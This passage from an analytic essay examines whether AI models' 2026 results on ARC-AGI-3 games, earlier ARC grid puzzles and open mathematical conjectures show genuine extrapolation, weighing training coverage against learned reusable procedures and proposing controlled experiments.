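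On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects, while the adapted setup preserves its reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long histories. Neither change gives the model information about a game, but the effect was still large. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the low scores earlier in the year may therefore reflect poor memory more than an inability to work out new rules.

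In the Foundation's tests, tools that researchers had built by hand for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game and left it at 0% on another. With such tools, the researchers have done much of the extrapolation themselves, as Rocha and colleagues argue about built-in structure generally.

A model that could only repeat its training data would fail these games. The Foundation had not published the private ones, and the winning actions depend on rules that the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's rules in a compact notation of its own, used them to plan, and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. (The companies' servers do receive some of the private games during testing, which creates a small risk of leaks.)

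*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) provides further evidence of learning during play. Frieder's system was built from an openly available model and ran without internet access. It tests guesses about a game with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training its parameters on the test games.

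### Why the games don't test a single environment

These results are not evidence of extrapolation from a single environment, because the player receives data from the new environment. Each action shows the player how the game responds, so it is more like a labelled point from beyond the training window than a query the model must answer unaided. The games therefore mainly test how quickly a model can learn. Later levels require some extrapolation because they combine mechanics from earlier ones, but the player can correct its mistakes there too.

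The other reason is the breadth of training. The Foundation argues that a developer could generate millions of puzzles like those in a benchmark, have a model solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Training would then cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that the model would need to adapt little during the test.

The Foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. As evidence, the Foundation reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. These are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt contained only the numbers and did not name the benchmark. This shows that the model had learned the format, though not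 how many similar puzzles it had trained on. A developer could generate practice games for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way, and it would be impossible to tell from a score alone whether one had.

Success on the grid puzzles predicted success on the games poorly, as these scores from ARC Prize's results table show.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
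| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 carried over to the games less than one might expect if they reflected a general ability to infer rules. But the games also require exploration and memory, and the setups were not all the same. GPT-5.6's score comes from the standard setup and GPT-6's from the adapted one, so part of the gap between them in the table is due to the setup.

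### Proofs of open conjectures

In 2026, AI models also proved or refuted several long-standing mathematical conjectures. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI notes. The conjecture holds that if removing any one edge from a network of points and edges never disconnects points that were connected, then the network has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice.

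Nobody had published a proof of these conjectures, so the models cannot have copied one. But a proof differs from the predictions discussed so far. The cycle theorem applies to networks of every size, yet the model only had to write one finite proof rather than give a correct answer for each size. The theorem then follows for every size by the rules of logic. The structural assumptions are the axioms, which mathematicians state explicitly, so the model does not have to infer them from data.

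When proofs can be checked reliably, a model can also make many attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof. A prediction of an unknown function's value at $x = 6$ from data between $-3$ and 3 cannot be checked this way, so more attempts would only produce more guesses. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that models can combine known steps in new ways, but weak evidence about how they predict without feedback.

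### Coverage or reusable procedures

There are two main explanations for large models' ability to handle unfamiliar problems. According to the first, varied training data help answer questions that data from a single environment leave open. For example, drawings provide evidence that an animal's texture can change while its name stays the same. A model then does well on a query because some of its very many training examples were similar to it in the ways that matter.

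*ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and training can use exact feedback, whereas human reasoning does not depend on such knowledge. It also describes models' ability to handle new domains as limited, but GPT-6 Astra's results less than five months later are evidence against this, at least for games.

According to the second explanation, training on many different problems teaches a model reusable procedures, such as forming several hypotheses and choosing an action that distinguishes between them. Such a procedure can work on a game that resembles nothing in the training data. GPT-6 Astra's compact notes fit this explanation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, calls the system impressive for building such symbolic models. He also says the key unknown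 is how robust the ability is, and that too little is public about how the system works.

Both explanations predict that more varied training helps, so improvement with scale can't distinguish them. They differ on what happens when developers replace one kind of data with something unrelated. If coverage matters most, performance on the missing kind should depend on the most similar data that remains, and the unrelated data should make little difference. If models learn procedures, the unrelated data should help.

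The controlled studies give some support to both explanations. CLIP lost accuracy on drawings, and training on more photographs did not restore it, which fits the coverage explanation. Cooper and colleagues' results fit the other explanation, because showing networks aeroplanes in all orientations helped them recognise abstract block figures from new angles. The letter puzzles fit the coverage explanation, but they involved only two operations, so the models had little reason to learn a general procedure.

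A larger version of the letter puzzles could test this. Twenty operations give 400 ordered pairs. Researchers could withhold 100 of them, spread evenly, and keep the number of training examples the same as with two operations. In training, about 15 different operations would follow each operation, so a rule like "after a rotation, shift" would no longer fit the data. High accuracy on the withheld pairs would show that variety can teach a model to treat the steps separately. A stricter test would define a new operation in the prompt.

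In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, far below the leading models, which were trained on much broader data. But those models are also much larger and can reason at length before answering, so the difference cannot be attributed to breadth alone.

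A cleaner comparison would use two models of the same size and design. One would train on a dataset whose full contents are known, and the other on the same dataset with every game and puzzle replaced by unrelated text. Both would then play ARC-AGI-3 with the same setup. If the second model scored almost nothing, that would favour coverage as the explanation, and if it scored nearly as well as the first, that would favour reusable procedures. Training two models of the necessary size would be very expensive.

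An easier test would be to train CLIP on the image collections with only the drawings of animals removed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions of everything at once, so their results do not show whether drawings of cars help a model recognise drawings of camels. If accuracy on animal drawings stayed close to its level with all the drawings included, CLIP would have learned something about drawings in general. A fall to the level reached with photographs alone would mean that the model needs drawings of animals themselves.
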